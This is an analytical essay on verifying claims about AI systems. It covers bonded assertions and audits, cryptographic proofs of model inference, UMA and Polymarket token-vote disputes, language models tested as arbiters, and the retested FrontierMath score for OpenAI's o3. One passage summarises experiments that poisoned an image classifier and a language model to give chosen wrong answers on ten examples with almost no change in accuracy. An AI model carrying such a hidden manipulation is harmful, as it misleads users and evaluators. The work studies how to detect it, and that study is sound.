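2. Each validator computes the answer and combines it with their own address in the same way. If the resulting number is below a set threshold, they have to respond. Validators who haven't computed the answer can't tell whether this applies to them.
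3. The asserter reveals the answer, and anyone who disagrees can challenge it as usual.
4. If the answer stands, the asserter can report validators who failed to respond when they should have. Each of them pays a fine. Half goes to the asserter, and the system destroys the rest.

Let *t* be the chance that a validator has to respond and *F* the fine. If the asserter cheats with probability *q*, a validator who checks can expect to earn *qR* − *C*, while one who doesn't can expect to lose *qL* + *tF*. Checking is therefore better by

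*q*(*R* + *L*) + *tF* − *C*.

If *tF* is greater than *C*, this is above zero even when *q* is zero. Validators therefore always check, so the asserter never cheats, which is the theorem proved by Conway and colleagues. They estimate that the scheme adds only $0.002 to each request if a run costs a tenth of a cent, one validator in a thousand has to respond, and the fine is about $1. If a check cost $20,000 and a validator had a one-in-ten chance of having to respond, the fine would have to exceed $200,000.

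The theorem compares checking with not checking for people who have already signed up as validators. It doesn't explain why they would sign up. If nobody cheats, a validator never earns a reward and spends $20,000 on every claim, so someone would have to pay them at least that much. The answer to a challenge also has to be hard to guess. If it were only pass or fail, a validator could skip the check and assume that the model passed, so the challenge would have to use the full record of the model's outputs. Even then, one validator could compute the answer and sell it to the others.

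Random audits can cost less because they check only some of the claims. If an audit always reveals the truth and happens with probability *a*, cheating loses money on average when

*aS* > (1 − *a*)*V*.

*EigenAI* uses the same condition for its operators. At $20,000 per check, auditing 5% of claims costs an average of $1,000 per claim, but the bond has to be more than 19 times what the asserter could gain by cheating. Suppose a false safety claim would let a developer release a model early and earn an extra $100 million. The bond would have to exceed $1.9 billion with 5% audits but only $100 million with 50% audits, which would raise the average cost of checking to $10,000 per claim. Frequent audits make more sense than larger bonds when claims are few and the gain from cheating is this large.

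### Proofs that need no challenger

A cryptographic proof avoids the verifier's dilemma by making the asserter show that the computation was correct before anyone accepts the result. Checking the proof takes much less work than producing it, so nobody has to repeat the computation.

Until recently, such proofs required far too much computation for large AI models. Conway and colleagues noted in 2024 that a proof for a language model with only a million parameters took about 80 minutes. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (February 2026) still described these methods as thousands of times slower than running the model.

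The cost has since fallen sharply. In November, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, a prototype that the company built with researchers at EPFL, MIT and elsewhere. A provider first publishes a commitment, a kind of fingerprint that ties it to one set of model parameters. It can then prove, without revealing the parameters, that this model produced a particular response. Anthropic suggests that such proofs could help protect customers from providers who secretly substitute another model, and help verify compliance with limits on the pace of AI development.

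FlashProve works with Llama 4 Maverick, an open model with about 400 billion parameters. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026), which presents a competing system, reports that each FlashProve proof takes up about 18.8 MB. By default, a proof covers a single token, the one the model rates most likely after a passage of 1,024 tokens. An optional mode covers every token of a stored reply but applies a looser test. FlashProve can't check the random sampling that models usually use to generate text, and a reply still passes if the provider cuts it short. The protocol has been proved sound in the computer language Lean, but the program that implements it has only been tested.

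*Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) puts the overhead at 70 to 95 times a normal run of the model. With that overhead, one H100 chip can process about 111 tokens per second, so a multiple-choice test with 1,000 questions, each 1,024 tokens long with a one-token answer, would take about 2.6 hours and produce 18.8 GB of proofs. A developer could easily afford this. Tests in which the model reasons at length or uses other software would be much harder to cover.

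Solberg's own system, Sable, proves a whole reply, including the model's random choices. Proving 4,096 tokens from Qwen2.5-32B, a model with 32 billion parameters, takes 92.5 seconds on one GPU, which is 41 to 50 times as long as running the model, and costs about 6.4 cents. However, each proof reveals a little about the parameters, and about 19,000 proofs would be enough to reconstruct them. Sable therefore suits models whose parameters are already public.

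Both systems replace the original model with a version that uses only whole numbers. Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, objects that companies do not run this version. In FlashProve's version, the most likely next token differs from the original's at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another. For Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B, the figure is 13.7%. Test scores can change much less. For two other models, Sable's versions scored within 1.6 points of the originals on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and within 1.7 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Neither test measures how often a model refuses dangerous requests.

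Solberg proposes serving the whole-number version to customers. It runs about as fast as a common compressed version when handling one request, and at 79% of that version's speed when handling 32. Song would leave the served model unchanged and prove randomly chosen pieces of its computation, allowing for rounding. With the default settings, a provider could skip just under half of the computation on every response and still pass. Lowering that limit to 10% would require 2,073 samples instead of 315 and about 6.6 times as much work for each proof.

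An auditor with access to the model may not need a proof. DiFR, a method listed by the AI safety research programme MATS, can detect almost perfectly from two output tokens whether a provider has compressed a model's numbers to four bits. But Song points out that such methods require the model's parameters, the full prompt and the random seed, which customers of a closed model don't have.

### What a verified evaluation would establish

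A developer could use these methods to back up a published test score. A proof, or a bonded assertion that survived competent checking, could establish that a particular model produced the outputs on the test questions and that a particular program calculated the score from them. This would rule out some ways of misleading the public, such as editing the answers or testing a stronger model than the one named. The developer could still sell a different model from the one it tested, so it would also have to prove that the same model answers its customers.

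The developer could still run the test 20 times with different seeds or instructions and publish only the best result, along with a valid proof. To prevent this, someone else would have to set the seed and the instructions in advance. The model might also have seen the questions during training. A proof about the model's answers doesn't rule that out, and audits of training like OVIG's have so far covered only fairly small jobs.

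A correct score can also fail to reveal tampering. *OVIG* reports experiments that manipulated the training of an image classifier and a language model so that each would give a chosen wrong answer on ten selected examples. All 20 manipulations worked, yet the image classifier's overall accuracy fell by only 0.08 percentage points, and the language model's rose by 0.024.

A proof also cannot show that a test measures safety. Suppose a model refuses all 1,000 dangerous requests in a test, and the developer proves that every refusal is genuine. The model might still comply if a user rewords a request or spreads it over several messages. Running the model again cannot show whether the 1,000 requests are a good guide to what real attackers would try, because that depends on facts outside the computation.

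## UMA and Polymarket, where token holders vote on what happened

Some disputes, such as whether a peace negotiation produced a deal, can't be settled by rerunning a computation. Someone has to read the evidence and decide, and UMA gives that job to the people who hold its token. Much of the public evidence on how well they do it comes from Polymarket, a prediction market where people bet on events such as elections, wars and company decisions.

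On Polymarket, people trade shares in the possible answers to a question. A Yes share pays $1 if the answer is Yes and nothing if it is No, so a price of 12 cents suggests traders see about a 12% chance of Yes. Once the event is over, somebody has to report the answer, and millions of dollars may depend on it.

*SoK* (Rahman, Al-Chami and Clark, 2025), a survey of blockchain prediction markets, describes two designs from 2014 for deciding outcomes. Truthcoin put outcomes to a vote and penalised some of the voters, while researchers at Princeton preferred trusted arbiters. Polymarket, through UMA, holds a vote only when people dispute the reported answer.

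### How the vote works

UMA runs its votes on a fixed timetable:

1. People who want to vote stake UMA tokens, which means locking them up. One token is one vote.
2. Voting rounds begin and end at midnight UTC. A dispute has to be at least four hours old to enter a new round.
3. For the first 24 hours, voters commit. They submit their votes in a sealed form that nobody else can read.
4. In the next 24 hours, they reveal what they submitted.
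5. An outcome wins if voters with at least 65% of all staked tokens have chosen it. Anyone who staked tokens but voted for something else, or didn't vote, loses some of them to the majority.

Because the threshold is a share of all staked tokens, a group with more than 35% can keep any outcome from reaching it.

Votes are sealed to stop lazy voters from copying others and to make it harder for dishonest ones to coordinate. But voters argue about disputes on Discord, a chat platform, where nothing stops them from announcing their votes.

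### What it would cost to corrupt a vote

Voters who want their tokens back must wait a week, and UMA's main security argument depends on that delay. UMA expects that if the holders of 65% of the stake voted for a false result, the token's price would drop sharply before they could sell. Their expected loss is the cost of corruption.

Suppose the staked tokens are worth *M* and the price falls by a fraction *d*. An attacker who owns 65% of them and would gain *G* from a false result loses money overall if

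0.65 × *M* × *d* > *G*.

All UMA tokens together were worth about $46 million in May 2026, according to Devor's (2026) investigation for the financial magazine Barron's, *Polymarket’s Most Contentious Debates Are Being Decided by Anonymous Crypto Votes*. Even if holders had staked every token, 65% of them would have been worth only about $30 million. If the price halved, an attacker holding that 65% would lose about $15 million.

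*The Oracle Is Not Enough* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) explains where the gain would come from. Once the true answer is clear, shares in the other answer sell for almost nothing. An attacker can buy them, push the vote the wrong way and collect $1 for each. At 2 cents a share, for example, $200,000 would buy 10 million shares, which would pay out $10 million after a false ruling. The $9.8 million profit is smaller than the $15 million loss, so the attacker would lose money overall.

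However, an attacker doesn't need to own 65% of the tokens, as long as the holders of 65% vote the attacker's way. An attacker who owned 20% and persuaded enough other holders would lose only $4.6 million when the price halved, so the same attack would make a profit of $5.2 million. The other token holders, including those who voted against the false result, would bear the rest of the loss.

Liu and colleagues also object that the penalty doesn't depend on how much an attacker could gain from a particular market. The token's value is the same whether voters are deciding a $10,000 market or a $100 million one. The fall in price also doesn't produce any money to compensate the traders who lost out.

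The argument also depends on people being able to tell when a ruling is false. If the question has two defensible answers, the token's price may hardly move, leaving *d* close to zero. Corruption is therefore cheapest in disputes with the least clear wording.

### Voting with the expected majority

UMA penalises voters for being in the minority, which is different from penalising them for being wrong. Suppose a voter thinks there is a probability *m* that the majority will choose Yes. Voters in the majority gain *r*, and the others lose *s*. The expected results are:

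voting Yes: *mr* − (1 − *m*)*s*

voting No: (1 − *m*)*r* − *ms*

Voting Yes is better whenever *m* is above one half. The voter's own view of the facts doesn't appear in either line, so it matters only as a clue to how others will vote. A voter who is 90% sure the true answer is Yes, but thinks there is a 70% chance the majority will vote No, does better by voting No.

UMA's design assumes that the truth is the easiest answer for voters to agree on. This idea comes from the game theorist Thomas Schelling, who studied how people coordinate without talking to each other. If two people would each win $1,000 by meeting somewhere in New York City tomorrow, many would go to Times Square at noon. Schelling called such an obvious choice a focal point. When the facts are plain, the correct answer is a focal point because each voter expects the others to see it too.

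In *Guessing Is Not Judging*, Hochgürtel (2026) argues that this often fails in the cases that matter, because the two sides would probably have settled without a dispute if the answer were obvious. When voters do converge, they might converge on a popular misconception or a shared prejudice, which Hochgürtel calls a "phony focal point". A voter who recognises the mistake still does better by going along with it, so a wrong result can be stable.

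A vote on whether Donald Trump talked to Xi Jinping in March 2026 shows how something other than the evidence can become the focal point. About $12 million was at stake, according to Devor. Trump had told reporters that he had spoken to Xi about the Iran war, but Chinese state media, which usually report such calls, never confirmed one in March. On 29 March, a UMA voter with about 10% of the vote announced a Yes vote on Discord, and the market's odds of a Yes rose as high as 96.5% without any fresh news. Polymarket then declared that there was no "consensus of credible reporting" that the two had spoken. Dozens of voters switched, and the answer became No. They may have found Polymarket's reading of the rules convincing, or they may simply have expected everyone else to follow it, and the reward for switching was the same either way.

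Hochgürtel also objects that UMA counts votes without producing a reasoned judgment, whereas arbitrators discuss a case with each other or at least have to give reasons that others can criticise. Hochgürtel concludes that the results are not arbitral awards, which a 1958 treaty makes enforceable in more than 170 jurisdictions. The loser of a UMA vote may therefore be harder to pursue for anything beyond the money that a program already holds.

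Many disputes have an obvious answer. Liu and colleagues found that more than half of the challenges they studied arose because someone had proposed an answer before the time set in the market's rules, and it is easy to agree that a proposal came too early. But most easy cases never reach a vote, so the objection that disputes rarely have an obvious answer is stronger for disputes that do reach one.

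### How often people dispute an answer

*Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I* (Nechepurenko, 2026) uses blockchain records to reconstruct what happened to 185,550 Polymarket questions up to 30 November 2025. People proposed 159,447 answers and disputed 1,604 of them, or about 1%. UMA says 99.8% settled without a vote, which implies a rate of only 0.2%.

The main reason for the difference is probably that most disputes don't lead to a vote. After a first dispute, newer versions of Polymarket's program discard the answer and request a new one. Only a second dispute sends the question to UMA's voters. Of the 1,604 disputes, 1,403 led to a new request. The median wait for a new answer was between 5 and 48 minutes, depending on the version of the program. The other 201 appear either to have gone to a vote or to have still been open when the data ended. For questions disputed twice, the median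 time to settlement was about three to four days.

Other counts use different numerators and denominators. Polymarket told Barron's that 0.21% of its markets had gone to a vote in the previous 12 months. *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (Wen, Zhou and Huang, 2026) found at least one dispute in 558 of the 140,582 markets that Polymarket listed in October 2025.

| Source | What it counts | Share |
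|---|---|---|
| Nechepurenko | Disputes per proposed answer | 1.0% |
| Wen and colleagues | Markets with at least one dispute | 0.4% |
| Polymarket | Markets that went to a vote | 0.21% |
| UMA | Requests that went to a vote, across all its users | 0.2% |
| Nechepurenko | Disputes that led to a vote or were still open, per proposed answer | 0.13% |

Votes have become more common as Polymarket has grown. Devor counted 354 in March 2026, more than three times as many as a year earlier. Market Briefs gives 230 contracts for April, up from 79 six months before. *The mysterious crypto judges who settle Polymarket disputes*, a Wall Street Journal investigation (Osipovich and Kessler, 2026), reports that more than 1,150 bets had triggered disputes in 2026 by mid-May. Seventy-nine votes in one month would be a surprisingly large share of the 201 or fewer in Nechepurenko's data for the whole period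 to November 2025, so the sources may define a vote or a contract differently.

Small percentages can also involve a lot of money. Wen and colleagues put the trading volume of events with disputes at $972 million. Volume counts every trade, including repeated trades in the same shares, so less than that would have changed hands because of the rulings.

Question creators also often clarify the rules. Nechepurenko found 1,549 such clarifications, almost as many as there were disputes. Of the clarifications that could be matched to a request, 83% came after the request had opened but before anyone had proposed an answer. Some traders may therefore have bet under the earlier wording. Polymarket's documentation says that added context shouldn't change a question's fundamental intent, but a clarification can still decide who wins, as one did in the Trump–Xi market.

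### Voters who bet on the result

UMA's voters are anonymous, but their votes and many of their bets are on public blockchains. The Wall Street Journal used these records to examine who was voting. Chepkova (2026), in *Polymarket’s Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions*, summarises the findings:

- In most disputes, the ten largest wallets (accounts that hold tokens) had more than half of the voting power.
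- At least 60% of active voters had direct links to Polymarket accounts.
- In roughly one dispute in five, at least one voter had money riding on the outcome.

Barron's found conflicts of interest more often. In a random sample of 50 votes from a four-month period, Devor found 36 that included voters with active bets on the question. In every case, they voted the way they had bet. The two newspapers used different samples and may have linked voters to bets differently, so the true rate is hard to determine.

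The perfect match between votes and bets doesn't prove that the bets changed the votes. Someone who sincerely believes the answer is Yes might buy Yes shares and vote Yes. Questions with a clear answer would provide better evidence, because voters who had bet on the wrong side would have to either accept their loss or vote against the facts.

Polymarket replied that voters have to stake tokens and lose some of them for incorrect votes, which gives them strong reasons not to vote against a verifiable outcome, whatever bets they hold. But in practice, an "incorrect" vote means a minority vote. If voters with bets make up the majority, the people who vote against them lose tokens.

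The penalty can also be small compared with a bet. Suppose a voter would lose $1,000 in penalties and missed rewards by voting with the minority, but would gain $50,000 if the answer is Yes. Voting Yes is worthwhile if it raises the chance of that result by more than two percentage points. A small voter probably wouldn't have that much influence, but someone with 10% of the vote might, especially if they announce their vote on Discord.

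Hart Lambur, who founded UMA, told Barron's that the conflicted votes UMA had identified "didn't shift the overall vote outcome at all". The newspapers had raised a broader question. Recounting without the conflicted votes shows whether they were decisive by themselves, but not whether other people voted differently because they expected the large holders to win.

One prominent voter, known as "Scout", admitted to regularly voting on questions he had bet on. He defended this by telling the Wall Street Journal that the alternative was "morons with no conflict of interest". He has a point, since people who bet on a question have a reason to study it. The same difficulty could arise with AI safety claims, because many of the people who understand them best work for AI developers or depend on those developers for access.

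### Four disputes about wording

The Ukraine mineral deal is the clearest case of a vote that seems to have gone against the evidence. The question was whether Ukraine would agree to a mineral deal with the United States before April 2025, and trading on it came to about $7 million. Liu and colleagues report that no qualifying agreement existed when someone proposed a Yes in March. Somebody challenged the proposal, but the final answer was still Yes. The word "agree" is open to some argument, since governments can announce agreed terms before signing anything. Liu and colleagues still treat the result as a failure of the settlement process, because public evidence showed that the market wasn't yet ready to resolve.

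In the summer of 2025, traders in a much larger market bet on the question "Will Zelenskyy wear a suit before July?" Ukraine's president attended a NATO summit in a dark jacket, shirt and trousers. Some people called this a suit, while others objected that the pieces didn't match or that he wore no tie. According to Wen and colleagues, people proposed and disputed both answers before the vote settled on No. The market had drawn more than $200 million in trading, and many of the losers blamed concentrated voting power and subjective judgment. Lambur rejected claims of manipulation. Everyone could see the photographs, so the voters needed a definition of "suit" rather than more evidence about the clothes.

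A Polymarket question about bitcoin sales by the company Strategy, formerly MicroStrategy, led to a dispute over whether a sale had to be announced before the deadline to count. The question was "MicroStrategy sells any Bitcoin by May 31, 2026?" On 1 June, Strategy told the US Securities and Exchange Commission that it had sold 32 bitcoins, worth about $2.5 million, between 26 and 31 May. The Defiant's *$60M Polymarket Dispute Over Strategy's May Bitcoin Sale Puts UMA's Token-Voting Oracle* (2026) quotes the notice that Polymarket posted for voters: "Confirmation achieved outside of the market's timeframe does not qualify." Traders who had bet on Yes replied that the question was about the date of the sale, not the date of the announcement. Protos' *Strategy’s BTC sale sends Polymarket into disarray* reports that the market resolved to No, and that some UMA token holders defended this by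 pointing to the date of the announcement.

Two of the traders, William Wood and Thomas Bush, sued Polymarket, its chief executive Shayne Coplan and others in New York on 3 July 2026, alleging breach of contract and deceptive practices, according to The Block's *Two traders sue Polymarket over disputed resolution of Strategy bitcoin sale market* (2026). They say in their complaint that the market's rules named the company's regulatory filing as the source for settling the question, as The Defiant's *Traders Sue Polymarket, CEO Coplan Over Strategy Market Decision* reports. These are allegations, but the suit shows that a vote by token holders doesn't necessarily end a dispute or keep the platform out of court.

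The most expensive of the four disputes involved a market with $345 million in trading volume, which required a "permanent" peace deal with Iran. In June 2026, the parties reached an interim agreement, and traders disagreed about whether it qualified, according to Dina (2026), in *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree*. An interim agreement might be one that the parties intend to replace, or one that covers only some of the issues. It might also end the fighting for good without being described as permanent. It isn't clear from the word "permanent" which of these counts, and nobody can tell a few days after a deal whether it will last.

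The word "material" in Google's promise to run new evaluations after a "material increase in performance" leaves the same kind of gap.

### Captured votes and unclear questions

These disputes involve two faults. The suit and Iran disputes are mainly about unclear questions, whose rules allow more than one answer, so that even voters with no bets would disagree. The Ukraine case looks more like a captured vote, in which people with something to gain push through an answer that the rules exclude. A wrong result could also come from voters who followed a mistaken majority.

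The Strategy case is harder to classify. The Defiant quotes the analyst Eric Conner, who accuses large holders of exploiting ambiguous rules to save their own bets. An unclear question makes capture cheaper. If Conner is right, it also makes this capture very hard to prove, because an honest voter could have read the rules as Polymarket did.

The remedies are different too. The obvious one for unclear questions is better drafting. Kalshi, a rival prediction market that decides all outcomes itself, told Barron's that it writes contracts with provisions for every possible scenario. Nobody can think of every scenario, though, and problems may be hard to spot in advance. The word "suit", for example, seems clear until someone wears a jacket that is almost part of one. Wen and colleagues gave four language models the rules of 1,098 markets, half of which later had disputes, and asked them to predict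 which ones. The best model was right 57% of the time, barely better than chance. Wen and colleagues conclude that disputes depend more on how events unfold than on how clear the rules look. Another possible explanation is that these models weren't good at finding ambiguities.

Clarifications can fix a question after an unexpected event, but they give power to whoever writes them. In the Strategy case, Polymarket's notice answered the point in dispute. An AI developer that could clarify its own claim after a challenge would have a strong incentive to choose the reading that saved its bond.

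Better drafting wouldn't prevent capture, so Liu and colleagues propose a second level of review. Anyone who thought a vote was wrong could post a bond to appeal it to a more trusted body. If that body found that the voters had been clearly wrong, it would use their stakes to compensate the traders. The system would also estimate how much someone could gain from a false result in each market, and would hold a vote only if controlling it meant risking at least that much. UMA's system doesn't tie the penalty to the possible gain.

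Liu and colleagues would also pay voters for the work of checking. In simulations using past Polymarket and UMA data, the necessary reward was at most about $120 for 99% of the markets the system accepted under baseline assumptions about the cost of checking, and below $500 under high-cost assumptions. Those sums are suitable for questions that a person can answer from news reports, but would pay for little of an investigation of an AI model. The reviewers also have to be trustworthy, and they can punish voters fairly only when the rules support only one answer.

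In a more modest change, UMA's newer "managed" oracle can let only approved accounts propose answers to a question. Nechepurenko notes that Polymarket's help page still describes proposing as open to anyone, and the blockchain records don't show how often the restriction applied in the past. People disputed 0.26% of first proposals on the version of Polymarket's program that uses the managed oracle, compared with 1.4% on the three versions that use its predecessor. Approved proposers may make fewer careless or premature proposals, but the versions also handled different questions at different times, so the restriction may not explain the whole difference.

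Limiting who can propose an outcome does not change who votes. It would also do little for AI safety claims, because the developer making the claim would be the proposer.

Polymarket once refunded traders after a vote and said, "We firmly believe that UMA got this resolution wrong." Its newer US platform doesn't use UMA's vote. Coplan has called the current process "messy" and indicated that improvements are coming, according to Chepkova. Polymarket still defends the vote on its international platform as more transparent and accountable than a single central decision-maker.

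### Language models as arbiters

Wen and colleagues tested whether language models, which have no bets on Polymarket and can read the evidence for less than a cent, judge disputes better than a crowd of traders. They used 259 markets that had at least one dispute and a final result. They gave five models web search, told them to use only information from before UMA's decision, and asked each model three times, taking its most common answer as its verdict.

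DeepSeek V3.1 matched the final result in 232 of the 259 markets, or 89.58%. Qwen Max matched it in 231 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 228. OpenAI's GPT-4o matched it in only 203, and a version designed for searching in 185. The better models were also fairly consistent, with Qwen Max giving the same answer all three times in 96% of the markets.

These figures measure agreement with UMA, because Wen and colleagues treated UMA's result as the correct answer. If UMA was wrong about a market, a model was marked right for making the same mistake and wrong for giving the correct answer. Suppose that all 259 questions had yes-or-no answers and that UMA was wrong about 26 of them. DeepSeek disagreed with UMA 27 times. If those disagreements included all 26 of UMA's mistakes, DeepSeek was right 258 times. If they included none of them, it was right 206 times. Its score of 89.58% is therefore compatible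 with an accuracy anywhere from about 80% to nearly 100%.

The choice of markets also makes the score hard to interpret. Wen and colleagues included any market with a dispute and a final result. Most disputes on Polymarket lead only to a new proposal, so some of the 259 markets probably never went to a vote. In many, the first answer may have come too early, and the right one may have been obvious by the time the models were tested. The test is weaker evidence of how they would handle a dispute over a word like "permanent".

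A model might also predict the vote instead of judging the facts. Before a vote ends, the web may contain market prices, Polymarket's clarifications and arguments about which side is winning. A model that relied on these would often agree with UMA, but it would be no more independent than a voter who copies the majority.

Comparing models with a different authority helps only a little. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (Kota, 2026) tested three fairly small or older models, GPT-5 Nano, DeepSeek V3 and Llama 3.3 70B, on 1,189 questions from Kalshi, whose staff decide the outcomes. The models received the same search results and voted independently, with more weight on confident answers. Their combined vote matched Kalshi's result 83.43% of the time, only one percentage point better than the best single model, because they tended to make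 the same mistakes.

When the models discussed their answers, agreement with Kalshi fell to about 76%, lower than for any of the models alone, because confident models that were wrong led others to change correct answers. Hochgürtel argues for deliberation on the assumption that better arguments tend to win, but in this experiment they often didn't.

Kota suggests using models only for questions on which all three agree with high confidence. That covered 47% of the questions, and the models matched Kalshi's result on 97.87% of those, or all but about 12 of 559. People would still have to decide the other 53%, which probably include most of the questions anyone would pay to dispute.

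## A retested benchmark score: OpenAI's o3 on FrontierMath

A test score should be less open to dispute than the meaning of the word "suit". If a developer says its model correctly answered a quarter of the questions on a test, a sceptic can give the model the same questions and count the correct answers. In April 2025, the research institute Epoch AI retested a model whose score OpenAI had announced four months earlier, and got a much lower result. Neither side had posted a bond, but the case helps show what a bond on a score would have to cover.

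### Two scores, four months apart

FrontierMath is a set of unpublished mathematics problems that Epoch AI announced in November 2024. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours, and a program can check the answer. OpenAI presented its o3 model on 20 December 2024, before releasing it. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said that existing models scored below 2%, while o3 could get over 25% in "aggressive test-time compute settings", as quoted in Business Ghana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower*. Test-time compute is the computing power a model uses while answering.

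OpenAI released o3 on 16 April 2025. *OpenAI's o3* (Crouse, 2025) reports that Epoch AI published its own results two days later, with the released model scoring about 10%. Chen had quoted the higher score from the results OpenAI published in December, but Business Ghana notes that those results also included a lower score consistent with Epoch AI's.

In between, the public learned that OpenAI had paid for the test. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* sets out the terms. OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 problems, and has the solutions to all but 50, for which it gets only the questions. Epoch AI was still finalising those 50 after the o3 announcement, so they offered little protection for the December score. Epoch AI also needed OpenAI's permission to reveal the company's involvement, and many of the mathematicians who wrote problems did not know OpenAI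 was involved.

OpenAI has said that it did not use FrontierMath data to guide o3's development. Later results give some evidence that a different model, GPT-5 Pro, did not rely on memorised answers. By the time of Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, OpenAI had the solutions to 28 of the 48 private problems in the hardest tier. GPT-5 Pro solved 3 of those 28, and 5 of the 20 that Epoch AI had kept back.

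### Why the scores differed

Epoch AI took no part in OpenAI's December runs. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* suggests three reasons for the gap. OpenAI may have used more compute, a more powerful scaffold (the software that gives a model tools and manages its work) or different questions. An early version of the benchmark had 180 problems, while Epoch AI used 290.

The released o3 was also a different model from the December version, as OpenAI later confirmed. ARC Prize, a foundation that runs the ARC-AGI reasoning tests, had tested the December version, which scored 76% on ARC-AGI-1 with limited compute and 88% with much more. The released model scored between 41% and 53% on the same test, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured*. Nobody outside OpenAI can say how much each difference contributed to the gap on FrontierMath.

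If OpenAI had posted a bond on Chen's statement, Epoch AI's result would probably not have been enough to win it. Chen was describing internal runs with aggressive settings, and Epoch AI tested another version of the model with its own settings, so both scores can be correct.

The timing would have been a problem too. A one-week challenge window that opened with the announcement would have closed in December, more than three months before OpenAI released the full o3 model. For a benchmark score, the window should open when challengers get access to the model.

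### What a bonded score would have to specify

A judge could have decided a challenge only if the assertion had settled several matters in advance:

| Term | OpenAI's December claim | What a judge would need |
|---|---|---|
| Model | An unreleased version of o3 | A named version that stays available until disputes end |
| Settings | Unclear | The prompt, the tools and the number of attempts |
| Compute | "Aggressive" | A limit for each question |
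| Questions | Possibly the 180-problem version | A named version, with any exclusions listed |
| Scoring | Unclear | An answer key and a rule for correcting it |
| Tolerance | None | The retest score below which the developer loses |

For example, a developer could claim that a named version of its model correctly answers at least 25% of the 290 private questions, with one attempt at each, Epoch AI's standard prompt and tools, and up to 1 million tokens per question. It could also agree to forfeit the bond if the model scores below 18% on a retest.

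Even minor scoring rules can change a score by several points. When Epoch AI tested a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google's servers failed to return a usable answer to 21 of the 290 questions after at least ten retries. Epoch AI marked these as wrong, which could have lowered the model's final score of 10% by up to 7 percentage points. A challenger would usually have to run the model on the developer's own servers, so the assertion must include a rule for counting such failures. Counting them as wrong answers could make an honest developer lose its bond because of an outage, but excluding them could let a dishonest developer avoid hard questions by making its servers fail on them.

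Outsiders cannot copy some settings. When OpenAI (2025) released o3, it warned that others might not be able to reproduce its web-browsing results exactly, because ChatGPT and the service for outside programmers used different search systems.

### How large a difference counts

Even with identical settings, two honest tests can give different scores. If a model has a probability *s* of answering a question correctly and the test has *n* similar questions, the standard error of its score is

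√(*s*(1 − *s*) / *n*).

A score of 25% on 300 questions has a standard error of √(0.25 × 0.75 / 300), or 2.5 percentage points. About a third of honest tests would miss the model's true score by more than that, so a retest result of 22% would not prove that the reported 25% was false.

The original score is uncertain too. If the retest uses 300 new questions of the same kind, the standard error of the difference between the two scores is about 3.5 points. The table shows what would happen with different tolerances if three developers each published a score of 25%. The honest developer's model does score 25% on average, while the other two developers have exaggerated.

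| Tolerance | Honest developer loses | Developer loses if the true score is 20% | Developer loses if the true score is 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 20% | 81% | Over 99% |
| 5 points | 8% | 50% | 99% |
| 7 points | 2% | 19% | 93% |
| 10 points | 0.2% | 2% | 50% |

A tolerance of 7 points would protect honest developers and catch most 10-point exaggerations, but it would miss most 5-point ones. With a longer test of 1,200 questions, a tolerance of 3.5 points would carry the same 2% risk for an honest developer and catch a 5-point exaggeration about 90% of the time.

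Reusing the same questions also helps, because the score then varies only through the model's randomness. Suppose a model always solves 50 of the 300 questions, solves another 50 half the time and never solves the rest. Its average is still 25%, but the standard error of a single run is only 1.2 points. The score can also stay the same while the answers change. GPT-5 Pro solved 6 of the 48 hardest private problems in each of two runs, one of them through ChatGPT, but Epoch AI found that the two sets of 6 differed.

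A developer can also get a higher score by choosing among runs. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, published in September 2026, reports each model's highest score at any "effort", a setting for how long the model works on a question. If five settings were equally good in the example above, the best of the five scores would be about 1.4 points too high on average. To avoid this, the developer would have to name the effort level before running the test.

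o3's two scores differed by about 15 points, which chance can't plausibly explain. If OpenAI used the 180-problem version, the standard error of the difference was about 3.7 points. A challenger could easily have shown that the two tests measured different things, but not that OpenAI's figure was false.

### When the answer key is wrong

A program can check answers reliably only if the stored answers are right. Epoch AI originally estimated that about one FrontierMath problem in 20 had an error, and it paid people to report mistakes. In May 2026, it announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The corrected version, released on 12 June, fixed 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original 350, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*.

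Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that models' scores all rose, while their rankings stayed similar. The old test had therefore marked some correct answers wrong, and both of o3's scores may have been too low. A judge who followed the old answer key exactly could have taken a bond from a developer whose model answered correctly. An assertion could let either side contest individual answers, but then mathematicians would have to settle part of the dispute.

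Models have improved so much that the test can hardly distinguish between the best of them. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected version of the hardest tier. That tier now has 41 private problems, so Astra missed only one.

The same announcement led to a smaller dispute over published scores. Fortune (2026) compared snapshots of the page and found that the score for a rival model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, fell from 87.8% to 78% within three hours and was back up to 83% the next day. The figures appear to be for FrontierMath's hardest tier, where they correspond to 36, 32 and 34 correct answers. OpenAI later listed 87.8% again. A spokesperson told Fortune that adjustments between an earlier draft and the published page were normal because the company always verifies results before publication. A bond would have required OpenAI to commit to one figure. Anthropic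 would have had the money and a commercial reason to challenge a low figure, but it would have needed access to the questions.

### Who could bring a challenge

Access to the questions is the biggest obstacle. Epoch AI can test any model on OpenAI's problems and publish the results, but it can't share the problems without OpenAI's written permission. Only 12 problems in the current version are public. On a 12-question test, a score of 25% has a standard error of 12.5 percentage points, so a retest on those would resolve almost no dispute about the score. If OpenAI had posted a bond on its FrontierMath score, the only outsider clearly able to check it would have been Epoch AI, which OpenAI had paid, and OpenAI could have refused to let anyone else see the questions.

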